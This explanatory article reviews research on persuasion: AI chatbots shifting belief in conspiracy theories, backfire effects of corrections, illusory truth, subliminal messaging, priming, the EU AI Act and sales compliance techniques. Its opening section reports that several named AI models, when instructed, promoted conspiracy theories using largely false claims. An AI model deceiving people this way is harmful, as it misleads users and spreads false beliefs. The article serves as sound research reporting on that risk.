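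The first experiment used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o with its safeguards removed. Participants' belief in the theory started at about 55 on a 0–100 scale. It rose by 13.6 points when the AI argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it. The ordinary version of GPT-4o had similar effects. None of the experiments had a control group, because earlier studies had found almost no change without persuasion. But participants were assigned at random, so the gap of about 26 points between the two groups doesn't depend on assuming that belief would otherwise have stayed the same.

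The average effects were about equal, but large shifts were more common among people who heard the case against their theory. Of these people, 16% changed their belief by at least 40 points in the intended direction, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it.

These participants were also easier to move than committed believers. In the earlier example, evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2 moved the believer from 80% to 89%, but it would move someone at 50% to 67%. So the new experiments don't show that an AI could persuade firm sceptics or make believers more confident in a theory.

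In the third experiment, the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. Arguing against a theory still reduced belief by 11 points, but arguing for one now raised it by only 4.6 points. In about 15% of the conversations where the model was supposed to promote the theory, it did not, and often argued against it instead. When it did argue for the theory, its effect was 64% as large as the ordinary version's, because a selection of true facts can still be misleading.

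The fourth experiment used four newer models, and the instructions allowed them to invent evidence. When the researchers told them to promote the theory, the results were:

| Model | Conversations in which it tried | Claims rated false | Change in belief (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 3.6% | −14.0 |

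Claude had at least as large an effect as Grok and Gemini with about half the share of false claims, so a higher share of false claims did not make a model more persuasive here. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theory despite its instructions. Developers can therefore build a capable model that resists this use, though the other three companies' models did not resist it.

After hearing the case for a theory, participants had a second conversation in which an AI told them it had misled them and corrected its false claims. In the first experiment, this correction left their belief in the theory 5.8 points lower than at the start. But it came immediately, and people misled by a chatbot in ordinary life may never get a correction.

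People were also less willing to spread a theory than to believe it. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation. The share who would post in favour of the theory fell by 24 percentage points after the AI argued against it. When the AI argued for the theory, the share rose by at most 9 points with any model, and none of the increases was statistically significant.

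Across all four experiments, people who trusted AI more changed their views more in both directions, while party and ideology made no reliable difference. This fits the Bayesian account, in which evidence from a trusted source should count for more. However, Costello and colleagues measured trust rather than assigning it at random, so people who trust AI may be easier to persuade in general.

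## Do corrections backfire, and do they change more than the corrected belief?

Corrections directly test whether people accept unwelcome evidence, because they tell people that something they believe is false. During the 2010s, many journalists came to think that corrections often strengthen the false belief. Researchers call this the backfire effect.

### The Iraq experiment

*When Corrections Fail* (Nyhan and Reifler, 2010) made the idea well known. In autumn 2005, 130 students at a Catholic university in the American Midwest read a mock news report of a speech in which George W. Bush defended the Iraq war by citing the risk that Saddam Hussein would pass weapons to terrorists. For some students, the report then described an official investigation that found Iraq had no stockpiles of weapons of mass destruction before the invasion and no active programme to make them. All the students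 rated how far they agreed that Iraq had such weapons but hid or destroyed them just before American troops arrived.

Among the 33 conservatives, 32% of those who read the report without the correction agreed, and 64% of those who read it with the correction did. Among the other 97 students, the correction lowered agreement from 22% to 13%. Nyhan and Reifler suggested that the conservatives had thought of so many objections to the correction that they ended up with more reasons for their belief than before. The researchers doubted that distrust of the press could explain the result, because people who distrust a report should ignore it.

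The sample of 33 people is so small that, if about half of them saw the correction, the 95% confidence interval for the 32-point difference runs from roughly zero to 64 points. The main analysis, which used all 130 students and a seven-point scale of ideology, gave a clearer result. When Nyhan and Reifler repeated the experiment the next spring with a simpler article and question, the correction made conservatives less likely to believe in the weapons. It backfired only among those who considered Iraq the country's most important problem. Of the three other corrections they tested, only the one about whether Bush's tax cuts had increased government revenue backfired.

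The article therefore concluded only that corrections sometimes increase a false belief in the group most inclined to hold it. In a reassessment, *Why “backfire effects” do not explain the durability of political misperceptions* (2021), Nyhan complains that people often took the article to show that all corrections are counterproductive.

### Attempts to reproduce it

The largest follow-up, *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (Wood and Porter, 2017), tested corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,100 people. Wood and Porter chose divisive subjects, such as gun violence and crimes by undocumented immigrants, where backfire seemed most likely. They found no backfire, and on average both liberals and conservatives moved towards the facts.

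An early draft, covering 36 issues, did report one case of backfire, on Iraqi weapons, that depended on the wording, according to Poynter (2016). *The backfire effect* (Sippitt, 2019), a review for the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, explains that neither wording produced backfire in the final version. With the simpler wording, liberals accepted the correction and conservatives did not change their views, so conservatives' resistance on this question partly replicated even though the backfire did not. The new experiments took place about a decade later, when Americans probably cared less about the war, so they can't show how conservatives would have reacted in 2005.

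Vaccines are the other subject on which researchers have reported backfire. In 2015 Nyhan and Reifler found that correcting the myth that the flu vaccine causes flu reduced belief in the myth but made people who were very worried about side effects less willing to get vaccinated. Kathryn Haglin repeated the experiment in 2017 and did not find the backfire effect, according to PoliSciData's *Why the 'Backfire Effect' on Flu Vaccines Might Not Hold*.

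### Backfire through familiarity

In these studies, the supposed cause of backfire was a threat to people's worldview or a strong prior fear. A correction might also backfire because it repeats the myth, and this could affect even people with no stake in the subject. People tend to believe claims that sound familiar (see the next section), so someone who reads "apricot seeds do not cure cancer" might later remember only that apricot seeds have some connection to cancer.

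The evidence that corrections backfire is thin. *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences* traces the idea to an unpublished manuscript about a leaflet that set out myths and facts about the flu vaccine. Half an hour after reading it, people remembered many of the myths as facts, and they viewed the vaccine less favourably than people who hadn't read the leaflet.

*Misinformation lingers in memory* (Pluviano, Watt and Della Sala, 2017) reported a similar result with 120 people who read about childhood vaccines. A week after seeing ten myths paired with facts, participants believed more strongly than the control group that vaccines cause autism. *Correcting vaccine misinformation* (Ecker, Sharkey and Swire-Thompson, 2023) repeated the experiment with 380 people in Britain and added a group who saw the myths labelled as myths but without any facts. This format should be the most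 likely to backfire if familiarity makes myths more believable. Neither format increased false beliefs, immediately or a week later, even among the third of participants most hostile to vaccines. But with about 75 people in each group, the experiment could have been too small to detect a small backfire effect.

*Searching for the Backfire Effect* (Swire-Thompson, DeGutis and Lazer, 2020) cites a meta-analysis of ten studies in which corrections worked about equally well whether or not they repeated the myth. Fact-checkers therefore have little reason to avoid stating the myth if the correction is clear.

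### How unreliable questions can look like backfire

Swire-Thompson and colleagues argue that many reports of backfire may be measurement errors. Many studies measure a belief with a single question, which people often answer inconsistently. In the studies they reviewed, 37% of single-question measures showed backfire, compared with 8% of measures that combined several questions.

In a study with no control group, regression to the mean can make a correction look as if it backfired among the people who believed the claim least. Someone whose belief averages 2 on a scale from 0 to 10 might answer 0 one week and 4 the next. If a researcher picks out everyone who first answered 0, many of them will give a higher answer next time, whatever they read in between.

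Regression to the mean can't explain the Iraq experiment's result, because the experiment asked about the belief only once and had a control group. But unreliable answers also make small groups differ more by chance, so significant results from small studies tend to be exaggerated and may even point in the wrong direction.

*The Backfire Effect After Correcting Misinformation Is Strongly Associated With Reliability* (Swire-Thompson, Miklaucic and colleagues, 2022) tested this explanation in two experiments with 920 Americans. Participants rated 21 false claims, including one that the British spread Marmite is made mainly from meat, and rated them again three weeks later. Only one of the two groups saw a correction after its first ratings.

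In the first experiment, an average of 13% of people who saw a correction raised their belief in the claim by at least two points, compared with 24% in the control group. Without the control group, the correction might have seemed to backfire on that 13%. No claim showed significantly more of these increases with a correction than without one.

Belief increased after a correction most often for the claims on which the control group's answers were least consistent. The correlation between consistency and increases was −0.61 in one experiment and −0.73 in the other. Unstable answers will produce more increases almost by definition, so this is weaker evidence than it seems. Stronger evidence is that increases were no more common on claims that people considered important or had believed strongly, although the worldview explanation predicts they would be.

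### Could some groups still react this way?

Several studies have reported that corrections backfired in narrow subgroups. In one study of about 900 Americans, a news article corrected Sarah Palin's claim that Barack Obama's health reform would create "death panels" to decide who received care. Sippitt reports that the correction backfired only among Palin's supporters who knew a lot about politics.

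Findings like this are easy to get by chance. If a correction has no effect and a researcher checks ten separate subgroups, there is about a 22% chance that at least one will show statistically significant backfire. The subgroups showing backfire have also differed from study to study. In two studies by Nyhan and Reifler's team, people who were worried about vaccines became less willing to vaccinate after a correction. This is the closest to a consistent finding, but Haglin and Ecker's team found no such effect.

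Nyhan now considers backfire "extremely rare in practice". Wood and Porter accept that it might still occur when people are especially conscious of their political loyalties. To show that a particular group reacts this way, researchers would have to name the group in advance and repeatedly find backfire in it.

### Corrected beliefs and unchanged opinions

Corrections have another, much better-supported limit. They often change the false belief without changing the opinions that seem to depend on it.

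*Taking Fact-checks Literally But Not Seriously* (Nyhan, Porter and colleagues, 2019) reports two experiments, each correcting a claim Donald Trump made during the 2016 presidential campaign. In his speech accepting the Republican nomination, he had suggested that violent crime was rising sharply. Several weeks later, about 4,200 people in the first experiment read about the speech, and some also saw official figures showing a long-term fall in crime. The second experiment, with 1,500 people, took place on the evening of a debate and corrected what he had implied about job losses in Michigan and Ohio.

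Both corrections made people's beliefs more accurate, including those of Trump's supporters. In one version of the crime article, his former campaign manager Paul Manafort disputed the figures. Even then, supporters' average rating of the level of crime fell from 4.17 to 3.62, according to Reason. But neither correction detectably changed how favourably people viewed Trump.

Other studies of politicians' claims have had similar results. Sippitt also describes a different experiment on Trump's statements, in which both Republicans and Democrats changed their beliefs substantially but not their voting preferences. Barrera and colleagues (2020) found that correcting claims by the French far-right candidate Marine Le Pen improved voters' knowledge without reducing support for her.

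Correcting facts about a policy issue can also leave attitudes to it largely unchanged. Americans tend to misjudge how many immigrants live in their country, but Sides and Citrin (2007) found that giving them the correct figure had little effect on their attitudes to immigration. Hopkins, Sides and Citrin (2019) later reached the same conclusion. In the British vaccine experiment, showing people myths alongside facts reduced their belief in side effects and in the link with autism, but made no detectable difference to their willingness to vaccinate.

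### Why opinions often stay the same

One explanation is that an opinion rests on many considerations, so changing one of them has little effect. Suppose a supporter's rating of Trump is the average of ten considerations, each scored on a five-point scale, and a correction lowers one of them by half a point. The rating then falls by 0.05 points. If ratings have a standard deviation of one point, a simple experiment would need about 6,300 supporters in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that drop. The Trump experiments were much smaller, so they rule out a large loss of support from a single correction but not a small one.

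If this explanation is right, many corrections together should have a visible effect. Sippitt describes an experiment in which 370 Australians saw assessments of politicians' claims. They felt significantly less warmly towards a politician after learning that four of his claims were false and only one was true. When the researchers tried this in the United States, feelings barely changed. The number of corrections may therefore matter less where party loyalties are stronger, although two experiments are too few to be sure.

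Another explanation is that the opinion came first. Nyhan points out that people may accept a false claim because it fits what they already think. For example, someone who opposes immigration for cultural reasons may readily believe an exaggerated number of immigrants, and correcting the number doesn't address those reasons.

People can also accept a fact but interpret it differently, for example by blaming someone else for it or questioning its source. Trump's supporters did some of this when the article included the correction. Their beliefs about crime became more accurate, but they rated the article as less accurate and less fair.

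These explanations are compatible, and the experiments mostly can't separate them. As with the opponents of capital punishment in the previous section, an unchanged opinion isn't necessarily a sign of bias.

Facts sometimes change policy views. Nyhan and Reifler describe two experiments on welfare by Kuklinski and colleagues (2000). In the first, giving people in Illinois a list of facts about welfare did not change their opinions about it. In the second, students estimated how much of the national budget went on welfare and stated how much should. Some were then immediately told the true figure, which changed their opinions about welfare policy. Other researchers found that facts about crime and foreign aid changed opinions on those issues, and that information about education changed views on school spending and teachers' pay.

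The second welfare experiment probably succeeded because the fact bore directly on the opinion. Someone who wants 5% of the budget to go on welfare, and thinks 20% does, will want a cut. If she learns that the true figure is below 5%, she should, by her own standard, want an increase. The number of immigrants has no such direct link to most people's reasons for wanting more or fewer of them. But this explanation is tentative, because the two welfare experiments also differed in their participants and in how bluntly they presented the facts.

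### How quickly corrections fade

Estimates of how long corrections last vary a lot. In the experiment on Trump's statements that measured voting preferences, part of the change in belief had disappeared after a week. In the British vaccine experiment, people shown myths and facts had significantly fewer misconceptions than the control group at first. A week later the difference was smaller and no longer significant, partly because misconceptions had also declined in the control group.

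Other corrections have lasted longer. Three weeks after the 21 false claims were corrected, belief in them was still more than one standard deviation below the control group's first ratings. In another study, which Sippitt notes had not been peer reviewed, Nyhan and Reifler sent fact-checks to a panel of Americans over several weeks of the 2014 election campaign. In the final survey, correct answers were more common than in the control group, by 17 percentage points among people who knew a lot about politics and by 11 points among those who knew little. However, participants had to reread any fact-check they answered a question about incorrectly, which few readers do outside a study.

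Forgetting is probably only part of the reason corrections fade. Politicians and the media keep repeating popular political claims, whereas hardly anyone tries to persuade Americans that Marmite contains meat. In April 2011 Barack Obama published his full birth certificate to refute the claim that he was born abroad. The share of Americans who believed he was born in the United States rose immediately but had fallen back to its earlier level by 2012. Nyhan attributes such reversals both to the fading of the correction's effect and to prominent people who keep promoting the false claim.

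Most corrections also never reach the people who need them. Nyhan cites a study of Americans' web browsing before the 2016 election. Fact-checkers had examined some articles from untrustworthy websites, but only 3% of the people who read one of those articles also read its fact-check.

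## Can repetition or hidden messages influence people without their noticing?

False claims survive corrections partly because people keep hearing them. Repetition may also make a claim seem truer, even without new evidence. Listeners notice the claim but not why it has started to seem true. With subliminal messages, people don't consciously perceive even the message itself. Psychologists have tested both, and the evidence that repetition influences people is far stronger.

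### The illusory truth effect

Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977), in *Frequency and the conference of referential validity*, had people rate how certain they were that each of 60 statements was true or false, in three sessions two weeks apart. The statements were plausible, but few college students would have known whether they were true. They included the true statement that lithium is the lightest of all metals and the false one that the capybara, a rodent, is the largest of the marsupials. Some statements came up in every session and others only once. People became more confident that the repeated statements were true, whether or not they were, while ratings of the others did not change.

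Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect. They usually explain it by fluency, the ease with which people process information. A statement is easier to process the second time, and people treat that ease as a sign that it is true. This is often sensible, since true statements tend to be easier to process in everyday life. Fluency would also explain why people believe statements more readily when they read them in a clear font.

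*The truth about the truth* (Dechêne, Stahl and colleagues, 2010) pooled the early studies and measured the effect in two ways. People rated repeated statements truer than new ones in the same session by about half a standard deviation (d = 0.53). The rise between people's first and second ratings of the same statement was smaller (d = 0.39). Part of the larger figure may therefore come from new statements looking doubtful next to familiar ones.

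An earlier review found that 96% of studies on the illusory truth effect reported a significant effect, which suggests publication bias. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) later pooled 182 studies with 31,184 participants and corrected for this bias. Unlike the average effect of nudges, the average illusory truth effect stayed well above zero after the correction, at 0.37 standard deviations (interval 0.30 to 0.44).

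It is less clear how far this average applies outside the laboratory. Most of the studies used trivia, on which people have no opinion to defend. *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* shows that opinions don't fully protect people, but for news headlines the effect was 0.17, less than half the 0.41 for ordinary statements. Also, 361 of the 366 estimates come from experiments where the same people rated both repeated and new statements. The other five averaged 0.17, with an interval from −0.28 to 0.61, so researchers hardly know what repetition does when people have no new statements to compare with the repeated ones.

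### How much does each repetition add?

Most experiments show a statement only once or twice before the test, whereas an advertiser may repeat a slogan for months. Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, tested larger numbers. Americans saw obscure but true facts for four seconds at a time and rated how interesting they were. A week later they rated how truthful these facts and some new ones were, from 1 to 6. The average ratings were:

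| Earlier exposures | First experiment (51 people) | Second experiment (57 people) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.76 | 3.64 |
| 1 | 4.27 | 4.26 |
| 3 | 4.51 | – |
| 5 | 4.49 | – |
| 7 | 4.49 | – |
| 9 | 4.69 | 4.78 |
| 18 | – | 4.72 |
| 27 | – | 4.87 |

In the second experiment, a single exposure raised the rating by 0.62 points, and the next 26 exposures together added another 0.61.

The ratings level off sooner than a logarithm predicts, although Hassan and Barber describe the relationship as logarithmic because a logarithm fits the ratings better than a straight line does. On a logarithmic curve, each doubling adds the same amount. Hassan and Barber added one to the number of exposures, so new statements count as 1, statements seen once count as 2, and those seen 27 times count as 28. One exposure is therefore one doubling, and 27 exposures are nearly five. If the first doubling adds 0.62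 points, nearly five should add about three, which would take the rating past the top of the scale. The actual rise was 1.23 points, and none of the differences beyond nine exposures was statistically significant.

Both samples were small, and only a little over a third of the people who signed up stayed to the end and passed the attention checks. The experiments also differed from real persuasion in an important way, because nobody seemed to be trying to convince the participants of anything. Hassan and Barber describe a study by Koch and Zerback in which people read a newspaper interview with the founder of a microcredit scheme. The interview claimed one, three, five or seven times that microcredit had reduced poverty in emerging nations. Repetition seemed to make the claim more believable in itself, but it also made readers suspect that someone was trying to persuade them and trust the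 speaker less, which lowered their belief. Repetition may therefore work best when the audience doesn't notice it, for instance when the same claim comes from several apparently separate sources.

### Does knowing better protect people?

Repetition can make a false claim seem truer even to people who know the correct answer. Lisa Fazio and her colleagues found this in *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth* (2015), which tested claims that contradict common knowledge, such as that the Atlantic is the largest ocean on Earth. Researchers had long assumed that repetition has this effect only on people who don't know the answer.

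Fazio's team also compared two accounts of how people judge whether a statement is true. In the first, people search their memory and rely on how easy the statement feels to process only if they find nothing relevant. In the second, they answer "true" if the statement feels easy to process, and search their memory only if it doesn't. The second account fitted their data better.

*Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) disputes this conclusion. It reanalyses seven datasets with an improved version of the memory-first account and finds that the two accounts do about equally well. A new experiment with 198 people included claims that almost everyone would know to be false. Repetition had less effect on these (d = 0.17) than on plausible falsehoods (0.25) or true statements (0.37), and the memory-first account fitted much better. In a second experiment, students saw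 a hint before each statement, and some hints reminded them of the relevant facts. If people search their memory first, these hints should have weakened the effect of repetition, but they didn't.

The smaller effect on absurd claims has another possible explanation. Aktepe and Heck (2025), in *Modeling the link between the plausibility of statements and the truth effect*, show that it can arise even if repetition makes every statement feel more plausible by the same amount. Suppose that people call a statement true when its felt plausibility passes a threshold, and that felt plausibility follows a bell curve. An increase of 0.4 standard deviations raises the share who accept an ambiguous statement from 50% to 66%. If 2% accept a statement to begin with, the same increase raises that to only 5%, a change most experiments would miss.

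This may be why an earlier experiment detected no effect on the most and least plausible claims. Scientific American's *I Heard It Before, So It Must Be True* describes how Fazio, David Rand and Gordon Pennycook had 503 people judge 80 statements, from the obviously true to the absurd. Repetition detectably raised belief only in the moderately plausible ones.

Lacassagne, Béna and Corneille (2022), in *Is Earth a Perfect Square?*, looked for the missing effect with a finer scale and more repetition. They showed 232 Americans claims such as "Elephants run faster than cheetahs" five times each, then asked them to rate these and similar new claims from −50 (definitely false) to 50 (definitely true). New claims averaged −43.6 and repeated ones −41.2, so repetition raised the ratings slightly, but people still firmly rejected the claims.

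Only 53% of the participants rated the repeated claims as truer, and 28% rated them as less true. Each average came from only eight claims, so chance alone would lead many people to rate the repeated claims as less true, even if repetition made no one more doubtful.

Conspiracy theories are a more worrying case, because many people find them at least possible. In an earlier study, repetition had about four times as much effect on trivia as on conspiracy theories, but the trivia were also more plausible. Bowes and Fazio (2026), in *Does repetition increase perceived truth equally for conspiracy and trivia statements?*, repeated the study with 296 Americans and matched the two kinds of claim for plausibility. On a scale from 1 to 6, one earlier exposure raised belief in the conspiracy theories from 2.83 to 2.91 and in the trivia from 2.80 to 2.95. The difference between these two effects narrowly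 missed statistical significance in the main analysis (p = 0.061), but a secondary analysis found a small difference.

Both effects are much smaller than the half-point gains in Hassan and Barber's experiments. A rise of 0.08 points is less than 2% of the scale. When Costello and colleagues had GPT-4o argue for a conspiracy theory in conversation, belief rose by about 14% of the scale. The comparison is rough because the participants and theories were different, but it suggests that repeating a claim once without arguing for it raises belief much less than arguing for it does.

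### What weakens the effect

Repetition has much less effect on belief when people judge whether a claim is true the first time they encounter it. Ye and colleagues found an average effect of 0.10 in that case, compared with 0.42 when people did something irrelevant, such as rating how interesting the claim was, and 0.47 when they just read or heard it. Judging a claim probably brings to mind what people know about it. But the protection seems to wear off after about two days, so it would help little against a slogan that someone hears for months.

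When people first encounter a particular claim, indicating that it is false can do more. In studies that did this, repeated claims seemed slightly less true than new ones, by 0.18 standard deviations. This fits the evidence in the previous section that corrections rarely backfire by making a myth familiar. Telling people afterwards that a claim was false seemed to work especially well, while labels, such as a note that fact-checkers dispute the claim, made no reliable difference. However, some of these comparisons are based on fewer than ten estimates. General warnings that some statements might be false also made no detectable difference.

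It is also unclear how much belief these ratings reflect. A participant rating dozens of claims about giraffes and zippers has little basis for judging them except how familiar each one feels. She may give a familiar claim a 4 instead of a 3 without being willing to bet on it or repeat it to a friend.

### Repetition and liking

Repetition can also change how much people like something. In 1968 the psychologist Robert Zajonc showed people nonsense words, invented characters and photographs of strangers up to 25 times each. The more often they had seen an item, the more favourably they rated it. He called this the mere exposure effect, because the items came with no argument or reward.

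Repeated exposure increases liking only up to a point. Hassan and Barber cite a meta-analysis by Montoya and colleagues (2017), in which liking rose until about 62 exposures and then fell. This is the peak of an average curve, so it may not hold for any particular message. Advertisements seem to peak much sooner. Another meta-analysis they cite, by Schmidt and Eisend, found that attitudes improved for up to ten exposures and then got worse. People may tire of an advertisement faster than of a neutral shape because they usually recognise it as an attempt to sell them something.

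Mere exposure also works best on things that are new and neutral. It could help an unknown candidate whose name appears on every lamp post, but it is unlikely to do much for a president whom voters already love or hate.

Seeing something can make people like it more even if they don't recognize it later. In 1980 William Kunst-Wilson and Zajonc flashed irregular octagons for a thousandth of a second each. Participants then saw pairs of octagons and tried to pick the one they had been shown before. They were right 48% of the time, no better than guessing. But when asked which octagon they liked better, they picked the one they had been shown 60% of the time. This is some of the best evidence that a hidden stimulus can influence a preference, though changing which octagon people prefer is a much smaller effect than making them buy something.

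### Messages too brief to see

In 1957 the market researcher James Vicary claimed that he had increased sales at a New Jersey cinema by flashing "Eat popcorn" and "Drink Coca-Cola" during films, too briefly for anyone to notice. He said that popcorn sales had risen by about 58% and Coca-Cola sales by 18%. The claim caused a public outcry. Vicary never published his data, and in 1962 he told *Advertising Age* that he had collected too little to be meaningful. Researchers now generally regard the experiment as a fabrication.

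The Canadian Broadcasting Corporation tried the technique in 1958, flashing "Phone now" 352 times during a television programme, but phone use did not rise. The broadcaster had told viewers that it was sending a hidden message and invited them to guess it. Many wrote in to say that they had felt hungry or thirsty, presumably because they had heard of Vicary's claim.

Expectations also explain the apparent success of subliminal self-help tapes, which supposedly hide spoken messages under music or the sound of waves. In 1991 Anthony Greenwald and colleagues gave 237 volunteers commercial tapes for improving either memory or self-esteem, and swapped the labels on half of them. Neither the volunteers nor the experimenters they dealt with knew which tapes had the wrong label. After a month of daily listening, neither kind of tape had produced its advertised effect. But scores on both memory and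 self-esteem rose in all the groups, and more than a third of the volunteers believed they had improved in whatever the label promised. Customers' belief that a tape helped them is therefore not evidence that its hidden message works.

The most favourable evidence for hidden messages comes from Johan Karremans, Wolfgang Stroebe and Jasper Claus (2006). They flashed the name of an iced tea, Lipton Ice, for 23 milliseconds at a time while Dutch students did a visual task. The students then chose between Lipton Ice and a mineral water. Those who had been shown the hidden name chose Lipton Ice more often, but only if they were thirsty. In a 2011 follow-up, Karremans and colleagues found that the technique worked only on thirsty people who did not habitually drink the brand.

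These conditions are narrow, since the person must already want a drink, have no strong habit, and choose within minutes of looking at a screen that an experimenter controls. The hidden name may influence a choice between two drinks, but there is no sign that it makes people thirsty. The name is also only two words long, and nobody has shown that people can follow a hidden argument.

### Priming behaviour

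Related research used words that people could see but whose influence they supposedly didn't notice. In the best-known experiment, which John Bargh, Mark Chen and Lara Burrows published in 1996, students rearranged scrambled sentences. Some were given sentences containing words associated with old age, such as "Florida" and "wrinkle", and they then walked down the corridor more slowly than the others. Psychologists call this behavioural priming. If it were reliable, a persuader could steer people just by including the right words in a text.

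Stéphane Doyen and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2012 with 120 students, timing them with infrared sensors instead of a stopwatch. The words had no effect on walking speed. In a second experiment, they led some experimenters to expect slow walking and others fast walking. This time, students who had read the words about old age walked more slowly, but only when their experimenter expected them to. The experimenters may have given the students small hints without realising, so the influence probably came from them rather than from the words.

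One failed replication doesn't rule out every kind of priming. A 2016 meta-analysis by Evan Weingarten and colleagues of 133 studies found that priming people with words affected their behaviour, with an average d of about 0.35 and little sign of publication bias. But the average for nudges was even larger until researchers corrected it for publication bias, and several other famous priming results have also failed to replicate in larger studies. Until large preregistered experiments reproduce specific priming effects, the average from published studies is weak support for using priming to persuade.

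### The European ban on subliminal AI

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that use "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness" or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The ban applies only if the technique aims to materially distort people's behaviour, or has that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

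No experiment described here shows a hidden message causing harm of this kind. In the strongest result, a hidden message led some thirsty students to choose iced tea over water. The ban on subliminal techniques is therefore mostly a precaution in case someone finds a more powerful one. It hardly restricts honest persuaders, who have little use for messages that people can't perceive.

The illusory truth effect has much better evidence but doesn't fit the Act's wording well. People consciously perceive a repeated claim but don't notice its effect on their judgement. The examples of subliminal components in the Act's introductory text are sounds and images that people can't perceive. Even if a court read "subliminal" more broadly, a prosecutor would struggle to prove that a shift of a fraction of a point on a six-point scale had caused someone significant harm.

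The ban on deceptive techniques addresses a better-documented risk. The chatbots that Costello and colleagues tested raised belief in conspiracy theories using arguments that people could read in full, and those arguments included many false claims.

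## Do the techniques of sales and compliance manuals work?

The psychologist Robert Cialdini trained undercover with salespeople and fundraisers, and in his bestseller *Influence* (1984) he grouped their methods under six principles. People tend to return favours (reciprocity), stick to what they have agreed to (commitment) and want what is running out (scarcity). They also tend to defer to experts and officials (authority), say yes to people they like (liking) and do what others are doing (social proof, which the next section covers).

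Sellers often combine these techniques. Simply Psychology's *Compliance Techniques in Psychology* gives the example of a website that shows "only 2 left in stock" beside "14 people are viewing this item". If a customer buys, nobody can tell which notice worked or whether she would have bought anyway. If the notices are true, they also give her a good reason to hurry. Psychologists therefore usually test one technique at a time against a plain request.

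The principles are meant to produce compliance, which is doing what someone asks, with or without a change of mind. For example, someone may give a street collector a dollar just to get past him. But complying may also change a person's attitude afterwards. In a standard experiment, people write an essay against their own view. The theory of cognitive dissonance predicts that their attitudes will shift mainly if they feel they chose to write it. A replication across many laboratories found that attitudes shifted whether or not people had a choice, according to APS's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance*. This casts doubt on the usual explanation for why complying changes attitudes.

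### Starting with a small request

In the foot-in-the-door technique, the persuader first makes a request so small that nearly everyone agrees, then makes the one that matters. In the classic test, published in 1966, Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser phoned Californian housewives and asked a few questions about the soaps they used. Three days later they called again and asked whether five or six men could spend two hours in the house listing all the household products. Of the women who had answered the questions, 53% agreed, compared with 22% of those who got only the second call. With 36 women in each group, the 95% confidence interval for this difference runs from about 9 to 52 percentage points.

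*The Foot-in-the-Door Phenomenon 40 and 50 Years Later* (2020) reports that meta-analyses have tended to find much smaller effects than the original experiment did, and that nobody has obtained one as large. When the experiment was repeated for that paper, the foot-in-the-door technique worked in Ukraine but not in Poland in 2003, and had no significant effect in either country in 2013. The technique also did no better than a plain request in a field experiment by Reingen and Kernan (1979), who asked people for information for a commercial purpose.

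Burger (1999), in *The Foot-In-The-Door Compliance Procedure*, suggests that results are uneven because the first request sets off several processes at once. Someone who has helped may come to see herself as a helpful person, or want to be consistent. But she may also feel pushed and resist. The technique works only if the first two reactions are stronger than the resistance.

### Starting with a request that people refuse

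In the door-in-the-face technique, the large request comes first. In 1975 Cialdini and his colleagues asked students to volunteer at a juvenile detention centre every week for two years. When they refused, the researchers asked them to take a group of young delinquents to the zoo for two hours. Half the students agreed, compared with 17% of those asked only about the zoo trip.

Cialdini attributed this to reciprocity. The person asking has made a concession, so the student feels obliged to make one too. But two hours may also just sound short after two years. To test this, the researchers told a third group about the larger favour without making them refuse it first, and 25% agreed to the zoo trip. This supports Cialdini's explanation only weakly, because each group had just 24 students and the difference between 12 agreeing and 6 agreeing narrowly misses statistical significance (p ≈ 0.07).

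The experiment has held up better than the foot-in-the-door study. Oliver Genschow and colleagues repeated it in 2021 with 410 people on the University of Cologne campus. Writing for SPSP, a society of social psychologists, Genschow says they found almost exactly the same pattern and that further analyses supported the reciprocity explanation. *Reciprocal concessions procedure for inducing compliance*, an entry in FORRT's atlas of replications, lists this as the only repeat on record and counts it as successful.

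The average effect across studies is small. *The Door-in-the-Face Persuasive Message Strategy* (2012), a meta-analysis of 35 years of research, found a correlation of 0.126 between using the technique and getting a yes. If about half of people agree overall, that means 44% agree without the technique and 56% agree with it. The correlation with doing what was asked was only 0.052, or about 5 percentage points, and was not statistically significant. The zoo experiment measured only whether students agreed to go.

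### Raising the price after a yes

A car salesman who uses the low-ball technique agrees a price with the customer, then claims to discover that the car costs $500 more. Cialdini and colleagues tested a version of this in 1978. They asked students to take part in an experiment, but mentioned the 7 a.m. start time only after the students had agreed. Of the students asked this way, 53% turned up, compared with 24% of those who knew the time before they decided.

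In *The low-ball compliance procedure*, Burger and Caputo (2015) pooled 19 published studies and found that 54% of people complied after a low-ball, compared with 33% of those who heard the full terms at the start. They added up the people in all the studies and did not correct for publication bias, so the true gain may be smaller. However, most of these studies measured real behaviour in ordinary settings, among people who didn't know they were being studied.

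Part of the effect seems to come from a feeling of obligation to the person asking. In two earlier experiments, the effect shrank or disappeared when a different person announced the less favorable terms. People also complied less if the researchers interrupted them before they could say yes aloud, perhaps because they had not yet made a public promise.

### Reminding people that they can refuse

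The simplest technique is to add "but you are free to accept or refuse" to a request. Nicolas Guéguen and Alexandre Pascual introduced it in 2000, when they asked people in a French shopping centre for bus fare and found that the phrase raised the share who gave from 10% to 47.5%. In 2013 Christopher Carpenter reviewed 42 studies of the technique with more than 22,000 people. The phrase doubled the chance of people agreeing, according to PsyBlog's *The One (Really Easy) Persuasion Technique Everyone Should Know*.

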